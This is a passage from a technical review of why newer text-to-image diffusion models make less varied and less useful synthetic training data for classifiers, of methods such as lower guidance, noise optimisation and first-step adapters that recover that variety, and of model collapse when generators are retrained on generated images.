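| Through FLUX's autoencoder | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Reconstruction lowered accuracy by about 14 points when the classifier could use only fine detail, but by just 2 to 3 points when it could use the whole image. All three autoencoders lowered it by nearly the same amount. So the autoencoder explains why generated images are weak in fine detail, but not why a classifier trained on FLUX.1-dev's images scored 26 points lower than one trained on Stable Diffusion 1.5's.

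Texture faults as a whole are also unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. Detailed captions barely improved texture or fine detail, yet they restored much of the training value of the newer models' images.

### What caption prompts restore

For the second set of prompts, Adamkiewicz and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, describe each real training photograph in two or three sentences covering the foreground, the background and all visible objects. Each prompt was the class name followed by one of these captions. A prompt for a golden retriever might specify a close-up side view, a collar and falling snow.

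Classifiers were more accurate on real photographs when their training images were generated from captions instead of class names, and the improvement was largest for the newer models. With class names, Qwen-Image ranked last and FLUX.1 schnell fourth from last, but both performed well with captions, as did Stable Diffusion 3.5. The paper shows these results in graphs without listing the numbers. Classifiers trained on real photographs were still more accurate than those trained on generated images.

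A further experiment suggests that the extra variety comes more from new captions than from new seeds. The researchers trained classifiers on between 50 and 400 images per category, using three kinds of prompt: the class name, 500 different captions per category with one image each, and 100 captions per category with five images each. For Qwen-Image, FLUX.1 schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5, adding images helped much less with class names than with captions. Using 100 captions instead of 500 also hurt results more for these models than for the others.

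A formula from survey sampling shows why this would happen if the prompt supplies most of the variety. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between prompts. For estimating an average, N images made from prompts with m seeds each are worth about

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

images that each have their own prompt. With 500 images and five seeds per caption, the result is 357 if ρ = 0.1 and 109 if ρ = 0.9. Training a classifier is more complicated than estimating an average, but the same reasoning applies. If the seed changes little, five images of one caption teach the classifier hardly more than one.

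This suggests that much of the variety in newer models' images now comes from the prompt instead of the seed, as one would expect from longer training captions and stronger text encoders. It would also explain why models that follow prompts more closely make worse training images from class names, because a class name leaves nearly all of the variety to the seed.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how captions affect density and coverage. In the introduction, they write that captions make the images more compact, with high density and low coverage. In the results, they write that captions raise coverage and lower density, and in the discussion that captions "improve both density and coverage". On their project page, they again report higher coverage and lower density. This is probably correct, since it also fits the higher accuracy.

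The rise in coverage may overstate how much variety captions restore. The captions describe the same photographs used to measure coverage, so each generated image has a particular reference photograph to resemble. The gain in accuracy is better evidence because the classifiers were tested on different photographs.

The researchers consider caption prompts a best case and not a practical solution, because the captions are made from real photographs, which someone short of photographs doesn't have. Captioning a large collection also takes a lot of computation. Someone who did have these 100,000 photographs could train on them directly and reach 73.0%.

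Captions that a language model writes without seeing any photographs may not work as well as captions of real photographs. Fan and colleagues found that captions of real photographs gave 55.0% accuracy, while invented sentences gave 38.4%, which was worse than using the class name alone. Those sentences came from a small, older language model, so a current one might do better. The captions must vary in the way real photographs do while still producing a recognisable object.

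### Limits of the comparison

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used one guidance scale for all generators, but Fan and colleagues found that the best scale differs from model to model. A scale of 2.0 suits Stable Diffusion but may suit some newer models less well. In Fan and colleagues' tests with class names, raising the scale from 1.5 to 10 reduced accuracy from 48.1% to 26.1%. This 22-point loss is larger than the gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, but smaller than the gap of almost 36 points between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Qwen-Image. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different numbers of categories, but it suggests that a poorly matched scale could account for some of the smaller differences between generators and probably not the largest.

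Image size may also have put some newer models at a disadvantage. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Qwen-Image were designed mainly for images of about a megapixel, which have four times as many pixels as the 512 × 512 images in the test. Neither paper on the decline tested how much image size matters.

All the classification results come from ImageNet categories, mostly common objects and animals. Results could differ for medical images or for specialised tasks such as identifying aircraft, where wrong details matter more. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used only 500 images per category and tested only open models. They acknowledge that larger training sets or closed models might give different results, though they argue that closed models are less useful for this purpose because few people can generate images with them in bulk.

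The size of the decline also depends on the set-up. Accuracy fell by 15 points between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL in the comparison by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, but by only 6 in the one by Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, who used fewer categories, more than twice as many images per category and a different classifier. The most secure finding is that version 1.5 gives higher accuracy than 2.1 and XL when the prompt is only a class name, which held in both comparisons.

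## Ways to recover variety and training value

A user can recover variety by changing how a slow model samples, by repairing a fast model, or by choosing more carefully which images to generate. Most of the methods published in 2026 aim to produce four or eight different pictures from one prompt, and their developers tested them only with diversity and quality scores. For training data, a better test is to train a classifier on the generated images and measure its accuracy on real photographs.

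Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Useful*, ran this test on several of the methods. They generated 500 images for each of 100 ImageNet categories, using eight short templates such as "a close-up photo of a" followed by the category name. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set, keeping the prompts, seeds and training procedure the same within each comparison. Training on 500 real photographs per category gave 77.1% accuracy.

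### Lower guidance

Lowering the guidance scale is the remedy that adds the least compute, and turning guidance off (a scale of 1) halves the number of network runs. The table gives accuracy on the 100 categories.

| Generator | Usual guidance | Accuracy | Low guidance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7.5 | 32.9% | 2 | 52.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 7.5 | 30.0% | 1 | 49.8% |
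| Stable Diffusion XL | 5 | 28.6% | 2 | 32.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 3.5 | 21.1% | 1 | 44.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 3.5 | 12.6% | 1 | 30.6% |
| Z-Image | default | 17.6% | 1 | 45.6% |
| FLUX.2 klein, base model | 4 | 23.6% | 1 | 45.1% |

Accuracy rose for every model and more than doubled for three of them, although the images became harder to recognise. A classifier trained on real photographs identified 79% of the guided images from the FLUX.2 klein base model but only 61% of the unguided ones.

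Guidance does most of its damage in the early steps. With the klein base model, guidance in all 50 steps lowered accuracy by 21.4 points, and guidance in only the first 10 lowered it by 17.5. Guidance that began after step 20 did not lower accuracy. A user could therefore keep guidance for the later steps, but the right starting point depends on the model. A published schedule of this kind gave 45.9% accuracy with klein, slightly better than no guidance, but only 40.7% with Stable Diffusion 2.1, where it still applied guidance in some of the sensitive early steps.

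These results suggest that guidance explains more of the decline in training value than the earlier comparisons implied. With guidance off, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Z-Image and the klein base model all came within about 7 points of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2.0 for every model, which probably put some newer models at a disadvantage. At that scale, the klein base model scored 34.8%, about 10 points below its unguided result, while Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored almost the same with and without guidance. Even at lower guidance, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-dev trailed version 1.5 by 20 points or more, though FLUX.1-dev has weak guidance built in even at a setting of 1.

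Without guidance, Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored higher than the newer FLUX.2 klein base model on the 100 categories (49.8% to 45.1%) and on all 1,000 ImageNet categories (44.1% to 37.2%), but klein led on a set of 200 categories (48.1% to 45.7%). The older model's lead of 6.9 points on all 1,000 categories is small beside the 28-point gap between klein's unguided base model and the fast version that Black Forest Labs released. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so the results may not hold generally.

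### New starting noise and internal features

Lowering the guidance scale does not help with most fast models, because distillation has already built the teacher's guidance into them. Four groups have instead changed the starting noise or the network's internal activations, without changing the weights.

Harrington and colleagues optimise the noise directly. Their program generates four images from one prompt, scores how different and how good they are, and works backwards through the generator to find small changes to the noise that would raise both scores. It repeats this until the set is varied enough. For SDXL-Turbo, the average Vendi score rose from 2.00 to 4.00, the highest possible for four images. The program optimised a closely related score, so this figure overstates the method's benefit. DreamSim distance, which it did not optimise, rose from 0.262 to 0.457.

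They also found a method that needs no optimisation and much less computation. Ordinary starting noise is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, whereas natural images have more power at low ones. Slightly strengthening the low frequencies of the noise raised the Vendi score of FLUX.1 schnell from 2.01 to 2.21.

Shi and colleagues optimise only the coarse part of the starting noise. They keep the noise's high frequencies and overall length fixed, because changing either tends to spoil the picture. Their program makes images one at a time and adjusts each new starting noise so that the image's features overlap as little as possible with those of earlier images. During optimisation, it scores a rough one-step preview of each image instead of running the whole sampling process.

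Li and colleagues look for a starting point at which the model's guesses with and without the prompt differ less, because a large difference goes with little variety. If U(z) is the size of that difference for starting noise z, their method makes one update:

$$z \leftarrow z - \eta\,\big(\tau\,\nabla U(z) + z\big) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi$$

where ξ is fresh random noise, η is the step size and τ sets the strength of the push. The term τ∇U(z) moves the noise towards a smaller difference. The other two terms keep it statistically normal. With η = 0.05, they shrink the noise to 95% of its size and add new noise with variance 0.1, so the variance goes from 1 to 0.95² + 0.1 = 1.0025. Generation with Stable Diffusion 1.4 took about 3% longer, and recall rose from 0.503 to 0.569. Coverage barely moved, from 0.596 to 0.597, and since odd images can inflate recall, the gain in useful variety may be smaller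 than the recall figure suggests.

During the earliest steps of generation, Bhat and colleagues push apart the activations that one block of the network produces for all the images in a batch. Pushing too far produces images that no longer fit the prompt, so the researchers pass the altered activations through the same block again and mix the result with the altered version.

| Method | What it changes | Generator | Images per prompt | Vendi score |
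|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | All of the starting noise | FLUX.1 schnell | 4 | 2.01 → 2.75 |
| Shi and colleagues | Coarse part of the starting noise | FLUX.2 klein 4B | 4 | 1.73 → 2.59 |
| Li and colleagues | One update to the starting noise | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 4 | 1.80 → 1.86 |
| Bhat and colleagues | Activations in the earliest steps | FLUX.2 klein 4B | 8 | 2.14 → 2.73 |

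The groups used different prompts and numbers of images, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. In most cases, the predicted scores for how much people would like the images fell slightly as variety rose.

None of these four papers reports classifier accuracy, but Bartkowiak and colleagues tested two of the methods on the fast version of FLUX.2 klein. Accuracy was 17.1% with images from the released model and 20.7% when the activations were pushed apart. With Shi and colleagues' method, it was 26.8% when each new image had to differ from four earlier ones and 29.9% when it had to differ from 32. Even the best result closed less than half of the gap to the unguided base model's 45.1%. One reason may be that a set of 500 images can still contain repetition when each image has to differ from only a few others. The tests are also inconclusive for both methods, because Bartkowiak and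 colleagues had to replace the activation method's published update rule, which had no effect on klein, and did not tune the settings for training data.

### A correction to the first step

Running the slow base model for the first step, as Gandikota and Bau did, restores a fast model's variety, but the user must keep both large models in memory. Two 2026 papers instead describe training a small add-on to imitate the base model's early steps.

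ReSeed, by Tang and colleagues, adds a constant vector to the output of each block of the network, only during the first step. For a four-step version of FLUX.1-dev, the vectors contain 233,472 numbers, about 0.002% of the size of the network. The training program runs the slow teacher over the stretch that the student covers in its first step and calculates the teacher's average velocity. It then adjusts the vectors until the student's first prediction matches that average. Training uses about 8,000 prompt-and-seed pairs and no real images.

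Adding the same constant for every seed can make seeds matter more because the network is nonlinear. Suppose one of the network's units outputs max(0, x) and receives −0.8 for one seed and −0.2 for another. Both outputs are 0, so the difference between them is lost. If the add-on shifts both inputs by 1, the outputs become 0.2 and 0.8.

Matching the teacher one seed at a time also makes the differences between seeds match. Let e and e′ be the student's errors for two independent seeds. The student's difference between those seeds is wrong by e − e′, and

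$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e - e' \rVert^2 \le 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e \rVert^2$$

so a small average error limits how much of the teacher's variation the first step can lose. The bound does not cover the later steps, which could still merge the images.

ReSeed raised the DINOv3 diversity score by 37% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, 39% for 3.5 Medium and 48% for FLUX.1-dev. The FLUX student's score rose from 0.158 to 0.234, close to the teacher's 0.242. FID improved for all three models, while human preference scores fell slightly. Tang and colleagues did not train classifiers on the images.

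### An adapter for training data

Bartkowiak and colleagues built a similar correction, but chose its design based on how well classifiers performed when trained on the resulting images. They used the unguided base model as the teacher and replaced several of the student's steps with one corrected prediction.

The fast version of FLUX.2 klein normally takes four steps. The first three move the latent from pure noise, at noise level 1, down to level 0.7175, and the fourth finishes the picture. For 16,000 pairs of class-name prompts and seeds, the researchers ran the unguided base model in small steps to level 0.7175 and saved the latent it reached, x\*. They then trained the adapter, a small update to the network's weights, to get there in one jump:

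$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert x_1 + (\sigma_a - 1)\,v(x_1, 1, c) - x^{*} \big\rVert^2$$

Here x₁ is the starting noise, c is the prompt, v is the velocity that the corrected network predicts, and σ_a is the noise level where the jump ends. With σ_a = 0.7175, the jump subtracts 0.2825 times the velocity from the noise. During generation, the program switches the adapter off after this jump and the original student takes its last step, so each image takes two network runs instead of four.

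They did the same for SD-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which then needs three runs. The ImageNet-1k column gives results for all 1,000 categories with 1,281 images in each, which matches the size of the real dataset.

| Source of training images | 100 categories | 200 categories | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FLUX.2 klein**, as released | 17.1% | 19.1% | 8.4% |
| Base model first, then the fast model | 39.9% | 43.7% | 30.8% |
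| With the adapter | 43.8% | 48.6% | 34.2% |
| Unguided base model, 20 steps | 44.7% | 48.1% | 37.2% |
| **SD-Turbo**, as released | 18.3% | 19.8% | 12.7% |
| Base model first, then the fast model | 36.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
| With the adapter | 43.7% | 41.3% | 32.1% |
| Unguided base model, 30 steps | 49.8% | 45.7% | 44.1% |

On ImageNet-1k, the adapter recovered 90% of the difference between the fast klein model and its unguided base, and 62% of the difference for SD-Turbo. With the adapter, klein generates an image in 0.10 seconds, compared with 0.57 for the unguided base. Preparing the klein adapter took 5.7 hours on one H100 data-centre GPU. Without retraining, it also raised accuracy on food, car and pet categories, including from 20.5% to 46.2% on pets. The gains persisted with other classifier designs.

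The researchers used the 100-category photographs both to choose the design and to report results, so those scores may be somewhat too high. They fixed the settings before the full ImageNet-1k test, so that result is more reliable.

The choice of teacher affected accuracy more than the size of the adapter. With klein, a target made without guidance gave 43.2% accuracy, a target at guidance 2 gave 31.5%, and one at guidance 4, the default, gave 20.1%, barely above the released model. (The unguided figure differs from 43.8% because this comparison used a finer grid of teacher steps.) Making the adapter four times as large changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

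To preserve variety, DP-DMD trains the first step of a fast student version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to follow its teacher, but the teacher ran at guidance 3.5. Training on the student's images gave an accuracy of 13.9%, compared with 21.1% for the guided teacher's images and 44.9% for the unguided teacher's. Adding an adapter trained on the unguided teacher raised accuracy with the student's images to 27.3%.

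Tang and colleagues' adapters followed guided teachers, so ReSeed might add much less training value than its diversity scores suggest. In their test, the teacher's guidance made little difference to those scores. But when Bartkowiak and colleagues tested klein, SD-Turbo and Z-Image-Turbo, adapters with default-guidance targets kept at most 32% of the gain in Vendi score. The two groups used different models and prompts, and no one has trained a classifier on ReSeed's images to measure their training value.

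Generating more images helps little if they are too alike. Going from 100 to 3,000 images per category raised classifier accuracy from 12.6% to 19.5% with the released klein model, and from 24.4% to 57.0% with the adapter. The classifier was therefore more accurate with 100 adapted images per category than with 3,000 from the released model. On ImageNet-1k, the released model's images gave 8.4% accuracy with both 100 and 1,281 per category, even though larger sets received more training updates.

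### Whether the extra variety caused the gain

Unlike comparisons across generators, the adapter experiment is close to a controlled test. It changed only one generator's first prediction and kept the classifier, number of training images, prompts and seeds the same. Classifier accuracy more than doubled, and differences in generator architecture, training data or text encoder cannot explain the gain.

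The adapter changes more than variety, however. These are the measurements for FLUX.2 klein:

| Images | Accuracy | Recall (DINOv3) | Recognised | Aesthetic score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 17.1% | 0.009 | 83% | 5.28 | 47.6 |
| With the adapter | 44.1% | 0.275 | 66% | 4.80 | 34.8 |
| Unguided base model | 45.1% | 0.492 | 61% | 4.81 | 33.0 |

Recall was about 30 times higher with the adapter. The images were also less attractive and harder to recognise, so neither clearer objects nor better looks can explain the gain. Changes in colour, texture or composition could still contribute, because removing guidance early affects all of them.

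Across 186 generated sets, recall correlated strongly with accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.87 within families of related models. Coverage correlated less strongly (0.63 with CLIP features and 0.30 with DINOv3), and recognisability correlated negatively. FID could be a very poor guide to accuracy. Unguided images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 had a worse FID than guided ones (50.2 against 28.0) but gave higher accuracy (49.8% against 30.0%).

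Two results suggest that more variety does not always raise accuracy. The unguided klein model had much higher recall than the adapted one but almost the same accuracy. Categories with larger gains in recall also did not consistently gain more in accuracy. The correlation between the two gains was +0.21 for klein and −0.21 for SD-Turbo. The extra variety probably explains much of the accuracy gain for a whole training set, but it does not predict which categories will benefit.

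### Choosing what to generate

Varied prompts can also recover variety. Captions of real photographs raised accuracy with the released klein model from 17.1% to 55.0%, but this method requires the photographs. Bartkowiak and colleagues also tried descriptions that a language model wrote from the category name and random hints about scene and viewpoint. These raised accuracy to 37.9% with the released klein model and from 18.3% to 29.6% with SD-Turbo, but lowered it slightly with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at guidance 2, from 52.1% to 50.2%. The descriptions therefore help most when changing the seed produces little variety.

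Language-model prompts also reduce the benefit of the adapter. With these prompts and only 100 images in each of the 1,000 categories, the released klein model gave 16.0% accuracy, compared with 14.5% for the better of two adapters and 13.5% for the unguided base model. SD-Turbo's adapter still raised accuracy from 12.0% to 18.9%. Klein's adapters may have lowered accuracy because their images are harder to recognise, which could matter more when there are few images per category and the prompts already vary. In a test on the 100 categories, an adapter trained on language-model prompts was 4.6 points worse than the released model with 100 images per category but 5.2 points better with 500.

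All of these methods make the training set before the classifier sees any of it. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues use the classifier itself to decide what to generate next, in a method they call Deliberate Practice:

1. They generate an initial set of images and start training the classifier on it.
2. At regular intervals they check its accuracy on a small set of real photographs.
3. When accuracy stops improving, they generate new images that the current classifier finds hard, add them to the set and continue training.
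4. They repeat this until the planned end of training.

To make hard images, they steer the generator with the classifier's entropy H, a measure of how unsure it is. A classifier that gives a picture 98% for goldfish and 2% for frog has an entropy of 0.10, and one that gives 50% to each has an entropy of 0.69. At each denoising step, the sampler estimates the finished picture x̂₀ and moves the latent in the direction

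$$\nabla \log p(x_t \mid y) + \omega\,\nabla H\big(f(\hat{x}_0)\big)$$

where y is the category, f is the classifier and ω sets the strength of the push. With ω = 0 this is ordinary sampling. An alternative is to generate a huge set and discard the easy images, but steering avoids the cost of making images only to throw them away, and cut the computation by up to a factor of five.

The researchers designed the method for training classifiers and tested it on that task. On 100 ImageNet categories, it beat earlier work with 3.4 times fewer images and a sixth of the training iterations. On ImageNet-1k, it did so with 8 times fewer images and 30% fewer iterations. Its classifiers also did better than ones trained on real photographs on two test sets of unusual images, such as sketches and artistic renderings.

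Hard images are not always useful for training. The classifier will also be unsure if the generator draws the wrong object, and training on that image with its intended label teaches the classifier a mistake. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose images vary a lot between seeds. Their method finds only hard images that the generator can make, so its savings might be smaller with a fast model that returns nearly the same image for a prompt every time.

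Someone with a few real photographs can also use them as a starting point for generation. The generator receives an altered photograph, such as a crop or a blend of two pictures, together with the category name. The photograph keeps the result close to real images, and the alteration adds variety that the seed may not. In Geng and colleagues' experiment, partly regenerated photographs trained better classifiers than fully generated images did, which supports the point about staying close to real images.

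Generated images can also supplement real ones. Bartkowiak and colleagues trained a classifier on 500 real photographs per category and reached 78.8% accuracy. Adding 500 images per category from the released klein model left accuracy almost unchanged at 78.7%, while adding adapted klein images raised it to 80.4% and adding adapted SD-Turbo images raised it to 82.2%. With all 1.28 million real ImageNet photographs in the training set, adapted klein images no longer improved accuracy on ordinary photographs (76.5% with them, 76.7% without), but they raised accuracy on sketches from 24.4% to 27.7%.

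## What happens when image generators learn from generated images

Unlike a classifier, which produces only labels, an image generator trained on generated images can pass its faults on, because its images can become training data for the next generator. In each round of this loop, someone trains a model on the current set of images and then uses it to generate the next set. If a model loses some variety, that variety is missing from its successor's training data.

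### A toy model of the loop

This toy model is only an illustration. It tracks one number, v, the variance of a generator's images as a share of the variance of real ones. Suppose that each generator keeps a share r of the variance in its training set, that a share a of every training set is real, and that real and generated images have the same average. The training set then has variance a + (1 − a)v, and the next generator's images have

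$$v' = r\,\big[a + (1-a)\,v\big]$$

Without real data, the variance after n rounds is rⁿ. With some real data, it settles where v′ = v:

$$v^* = \frac{ra}{1 - r(1-a)}$$

| Real share of each training set | r = 0.9 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None, after ten rounds | 35% | 3% |
| 10%, once settled | 47% | 19% |
| 50%, once settled | 82% | 54% |

The less varied generator does worse in every row, and repeated rounds of training widen the gap. After one round, the more varied generator keeps 90% of the variance and the less varied one keeps 70%. After ten rounds without real data, the more varied generator keeps twelve times as much as the other.

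If a generator loses only a small share ε = 1 − r of the variance in each round, the variance settles at roughly a/(a + ε) of its original level, where a is the real share of the training data. To keep most of the variance, a therefore has to be large compared with ε. A generator that loses 1% per round keeps about half the variance if 1% of its training data is real.

Some of the loss comes from random sampling. The standard way of fitting a bell curve to N images underestimates the variance by a fraction 1/N on average. With 1,000 images, the expected variance falls by 0.1% per round and would take about 690 rounds to halve. Guidance can remove far more variance per round, however many images there are. In the textbook example with variances 1 and 0.5, raising the guidance scale from 1 to 2 cuts the variance by a third.

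Theoretical work on diffusion models uses the same kind of mixture. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) mixes fresh real samples with samples from the current model in fixed proportions each round, and studies the distribution that repeated retraining approaches. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies how errors pass from one round to the next. The toy model leaves out a shift in the average image and outright defects, two kinds of error that matter in image experiments.

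### The first warnings

Sina Alemohammad and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in 2023 with *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*. They compared training loops that used no real images, one fixed set of real images, or fresh real images in every round. Without enough fresh real data, either the quality or the variety of the images declined.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the term "model collapse" widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. They found that language models and two simpler kinds of generative model lose the "tails" of the original data, meaning its rare cases, when trained indiscriminately on generated content.

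Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can easily miss them. If 1% of goldfish pictures show a pond, a set of 100 pictures has a 37% chance of containing no ponds. A model trained only on that set cannot learn to show ponds. With 1,000 pictures, the chance falls to about 1 in 23,000.

### Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on its own images

Many people fine-tune Stable Diffusion on a small collection of pictures in one style and post the results online, where others may collect them for the same purpose. Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, simulated this with four collections of 391 to 1,008 images: Pokémon characters, Kumapi drawings, butterflies and celebrity faces. Each image had a caption. Every round worked as follows:

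1. They fine-tuned the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the current images and captions.
2. The fine-tuned model generated one new image for each caption.
3. The new images became the training set for the next round.

At a guidance scale of 7.5, a common default, the images began to deteriorate in the third round and became unrecognisable two or three rounds later. Recall, which measures how much of the original variety the images cover, dropped sharply in all the experiments. Every round started from the same original model, so the damage passed from round to round only through the training images.

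The researchers varied eleven other settings, including the learning rate, the caption length and the number of images, but none prevented the decline. Guidance had the largest effect on how fast the decline happened, and both high and low scales caused collapse. At 7.5, colours became oversaturated, some features became exaggerated, and repeating patterns appeared. At 1.0, the images grew blurrier until they had no structure. The best scale was 2.5 for the Pokémon and Kumapi pictures and 1.5 for the faces and butterflies. Alemohammad and colleagues had tested only scales from 1 to 2 and found that collapse sped up steadily as guidance increased.

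Images generated without guidance are better training data for classifiers than guided images, but they may not be safe to use when each generator trains on the previous one's images. Although a classifier can benefit from varied images that are slightly blurry, a generator learns to reproduce the blur, and the next generator adds more.

Yoon and colleagues give a likely reason why strong guidance does so much damage. Their default fine-tuning always included the caption, so it did not directly train the network's predictions without a prompt. Guidance multiplies the gap between the predictions with and without the prompt. At a guidance scale of 7.5, this gap grew from round to round, and by the sixth round it was larger throughout the denoising process.

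They also borrowed a model of selective breeding from genetics, with the amount of fine detail in an image as the inherited trait. In this model, strong guidance is equivalent to breeding only from the 5% of images with the most detail. The trait's variance in the next round is the variance among the selected images plus a fixed amount σ² of new variation. Selecting the top 5% of a bell curve leaves 14% of its variance, so the total settles at σ²/(1 − 0.14), or about 1.16σ². The average keeps rising by about 0.31σ in every round, so the typical image drifts further from the originals even after the variance levels off. The toy model cannot show this drift because its average is fixed.

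A proposed remedy, ReDiFine, leaves out the caption in 20% of fine-tuning cases and lowers the guidance scale during denoising. It roughly matched the best fixed scale on all four collections without any tuning. In a longer test on the Pokémon pictures, image quality stayed similar for twelve rounds with ReDiFine, but not with a fixed scale of 2.5.

Real images helped less than the toy model predicts. In the toy model, a generator with r = 0.7 trained on 90% real images in every round settles at 68% of the original variance, barely below the 70% it reaches after one round on real images alone. In the experiment, FID doubled over six rounds with the same mixture. Defects, such as exaggerated patterns, can evidently spread from a small share of the training images. It is unclear how small, because the paper's text gives 5% generated images as enough to start the decline for Pokémon and 2% for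 faces, but the captions under the example images give 10% and 5%.

Stable Diffusion XL also deteriorated in the same loop. The researchers ran it at half its normal image width and height with settings chosen for version 1.5, so the test cannot show whether a newer, less varied generator collapses faster. The experiments also cover only fine-tuning on small collections, and a large model trained on hundreds of millions of images may decline much more slowly.

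### Adding other models to the loop

Images online come from many generators, and vision-language models write many of the captions. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025), in *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, built loops that include such models. They started with 1,000 captioned photographs from MSCOCO and repeatedly fine-tuned a Stable Diffusion model on images it had generated from the captions. (The text describes the model as version 1.5, but the tables say 1.4.)

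Over ten rounds, the variance of the images' CLIP features fell four times as fast as when the model trained on real photographs. The images also matched their captions better, partly because they lost background details that the captions did not mention. Newer generators likewise follow prompts more closely than older ones but produce less varied images.

Colours became more saturated, and pictures of various occupations showed women more often, although the fine-tuning captions contained no gendered words. When the researchers reduced the saturation after each round, the shift toward women reversed for most occupations, so a drift in colour can change what the images show.

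They measured FID after ten rounds for several versions of the loop:

| Training images in each round | FID |
|---|---|
| The model's own latest images | 253 |
| Images from the original model, with no loop | 242 |
| Own images, made at guidance scales of both 3 and 7 | 241 |
| Own images plus images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 207 |
| Own images plus images from FLUX.1 | 194 |
| Own images with new captions from a fixed vision-language model | 223 |
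| Own images with new captions from a model that also trains in the loop | 313 |

The first two rows suggest that the loop caused only a small part of the damage in this test. Ten rounds of fine-tuning on images from the original model gave an FID of 242, almost as bad as the 253 with the loop. Using images from a second, fixed generator helped the most. A fixed vision-language model also helped, but one that learned from the loop's output sped up the decline, probably because the two models reinforced each other's errors.

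FLUX.1 helped the most even though its images vary less between seeds than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. This may be because, with 1,000 different captions and one image for each, most of the variety comes from the prompts. Suppose that 90% of the variance lies between captions, and that a generator reproduces all of it but only half of the variance between seeds. If the captions stay the same, the total variance falls to 95% of the original after one round and never goes below 90%. With one class name as the only prompt, the same generator would lose half the variance in every round. A less varied generator should therefore do the most harm in a loop with few or simple prompts, which Hu and colleagues did not test.

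They also ran the loop on a captioning model, where the variance rose. Its captions used more words and described objects well but became less grammatical. Falling variance is therefore not a reliable sign of collapse in every kind of model.

### From new images to copies

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, trained a new diffusion model from scratch in every round. They used up to 32,768 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten categories. They measured the distance from each generated image to its nearest training image. The average of these distances, called the generalisation score, is close to zero if a model only copies its training data.

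With the larger training sets, the first models produced new images, but later ones mostly repeated their training images. The score fell almost exponentially over the rounds, and faster with smaller sets. With only 1,024 images, the model was already copying its training images in the first round.

The number of training images stayed the same, so the researchers checked whether their variety had changed. They estimated the entropy of each set from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbour. The images formed many tight clusters, and entropy fell sharply. Variance can miss this change. For example, suppose each image is a single number. A bell curve with variance 1 has the same variance as a set of exact copies, half at −1 and half at +1, but a model trained on the second set has only two different images to learn from.

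The entropy of the training set correlated with the logarithm of the generalisation score at 0.91. Part of this correlation may come from how they are measured, because both quantities depend on distances between nearest neighbours and shrink when the images become more alike. The link with variance was much weaker.

Shi, Wu and colleagues then tried to keep entropy high by choosing which images to train on. Their simpler method picks one image at random, then repeatedly adds the image farthest from all those already chosen. For example, if it has to choose three images from positions 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 9 on a line and starts at 0, it adds 9 and then 5, leaving out the near-duplicates at 0.1 and 0.2.

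When training images came from a pool of the real images and everything generated so far, this method led to an FID of 44.7 by the eighth round in one comparison, while random selection led to 75.7. On a set of face photographs, 65% of the images it selected for the eighth training set were real, compared with 12.5% for random selection. Much of its benefit may therefore come from including more real images, which it does without a detector for generated ones. In the toy model with r = 0.7, raising the real share from 12.5% to 65% would raise the settled variance from 23% to 60%.

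The method also helped when sampling used guidance. In a test on handwritten digits, guided samples of the same digit soon became nearly identical, and selection lowered FID at the eighth round from 66.2 to 22.4. But the experiments used tiny images and no text prompts, and the researchers say the selection requires a lot of computation.

### Replacing real data or adding to it

Most of these experiments discard all earlier images, including the real ones, after each round. That is a harsh assumption, because old photographs stay online when generated images are added. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) let real and generated data accumulate instead, and found that under certain conditions this stops the error from growing without limit.

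The toy model gives a similar result at first. Suppose every round adds one batch of generated images, the same size as the original real set, and each new generator trains on everything so far. The variance of the n-th generator's images is then

$$v_n = \frac{r}{n}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1} v_j\Big)$$

| Rounds | Replace, r = 0.9 | Accumulate, r = 0.9 | Replace, r = 0.7 | Accumulate, r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
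| 10 | 35% | 74% | 3% | 38% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 59% | under 0.01% | 19% |

Accumulating real and generated images across rounds makes the decline much slower but doesn't stop it, because real images make up only 1/n of the training set by the nth round. This assumes that every generator loses the same share of its training data's diversity. If most of the loss comes from random sampling errors, accumulation can work much better, because those errors shrink as the training set grows.

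Yoon and colleagues tested accumulation on the Pokémon pictures and the faces, and the images still deteriorated. They published sample images but no scores for this test, so it is hard to tell how much accumulation slowed the decline. At a guidance scale of 7.5, each round also changed the images systematically, and the toy model predicts a continuing decline in that case. Shi, Wu and colleagues trained on a fixed number of images drawn at random from everything accumulated, which saves computation but lets the share of real images fall.

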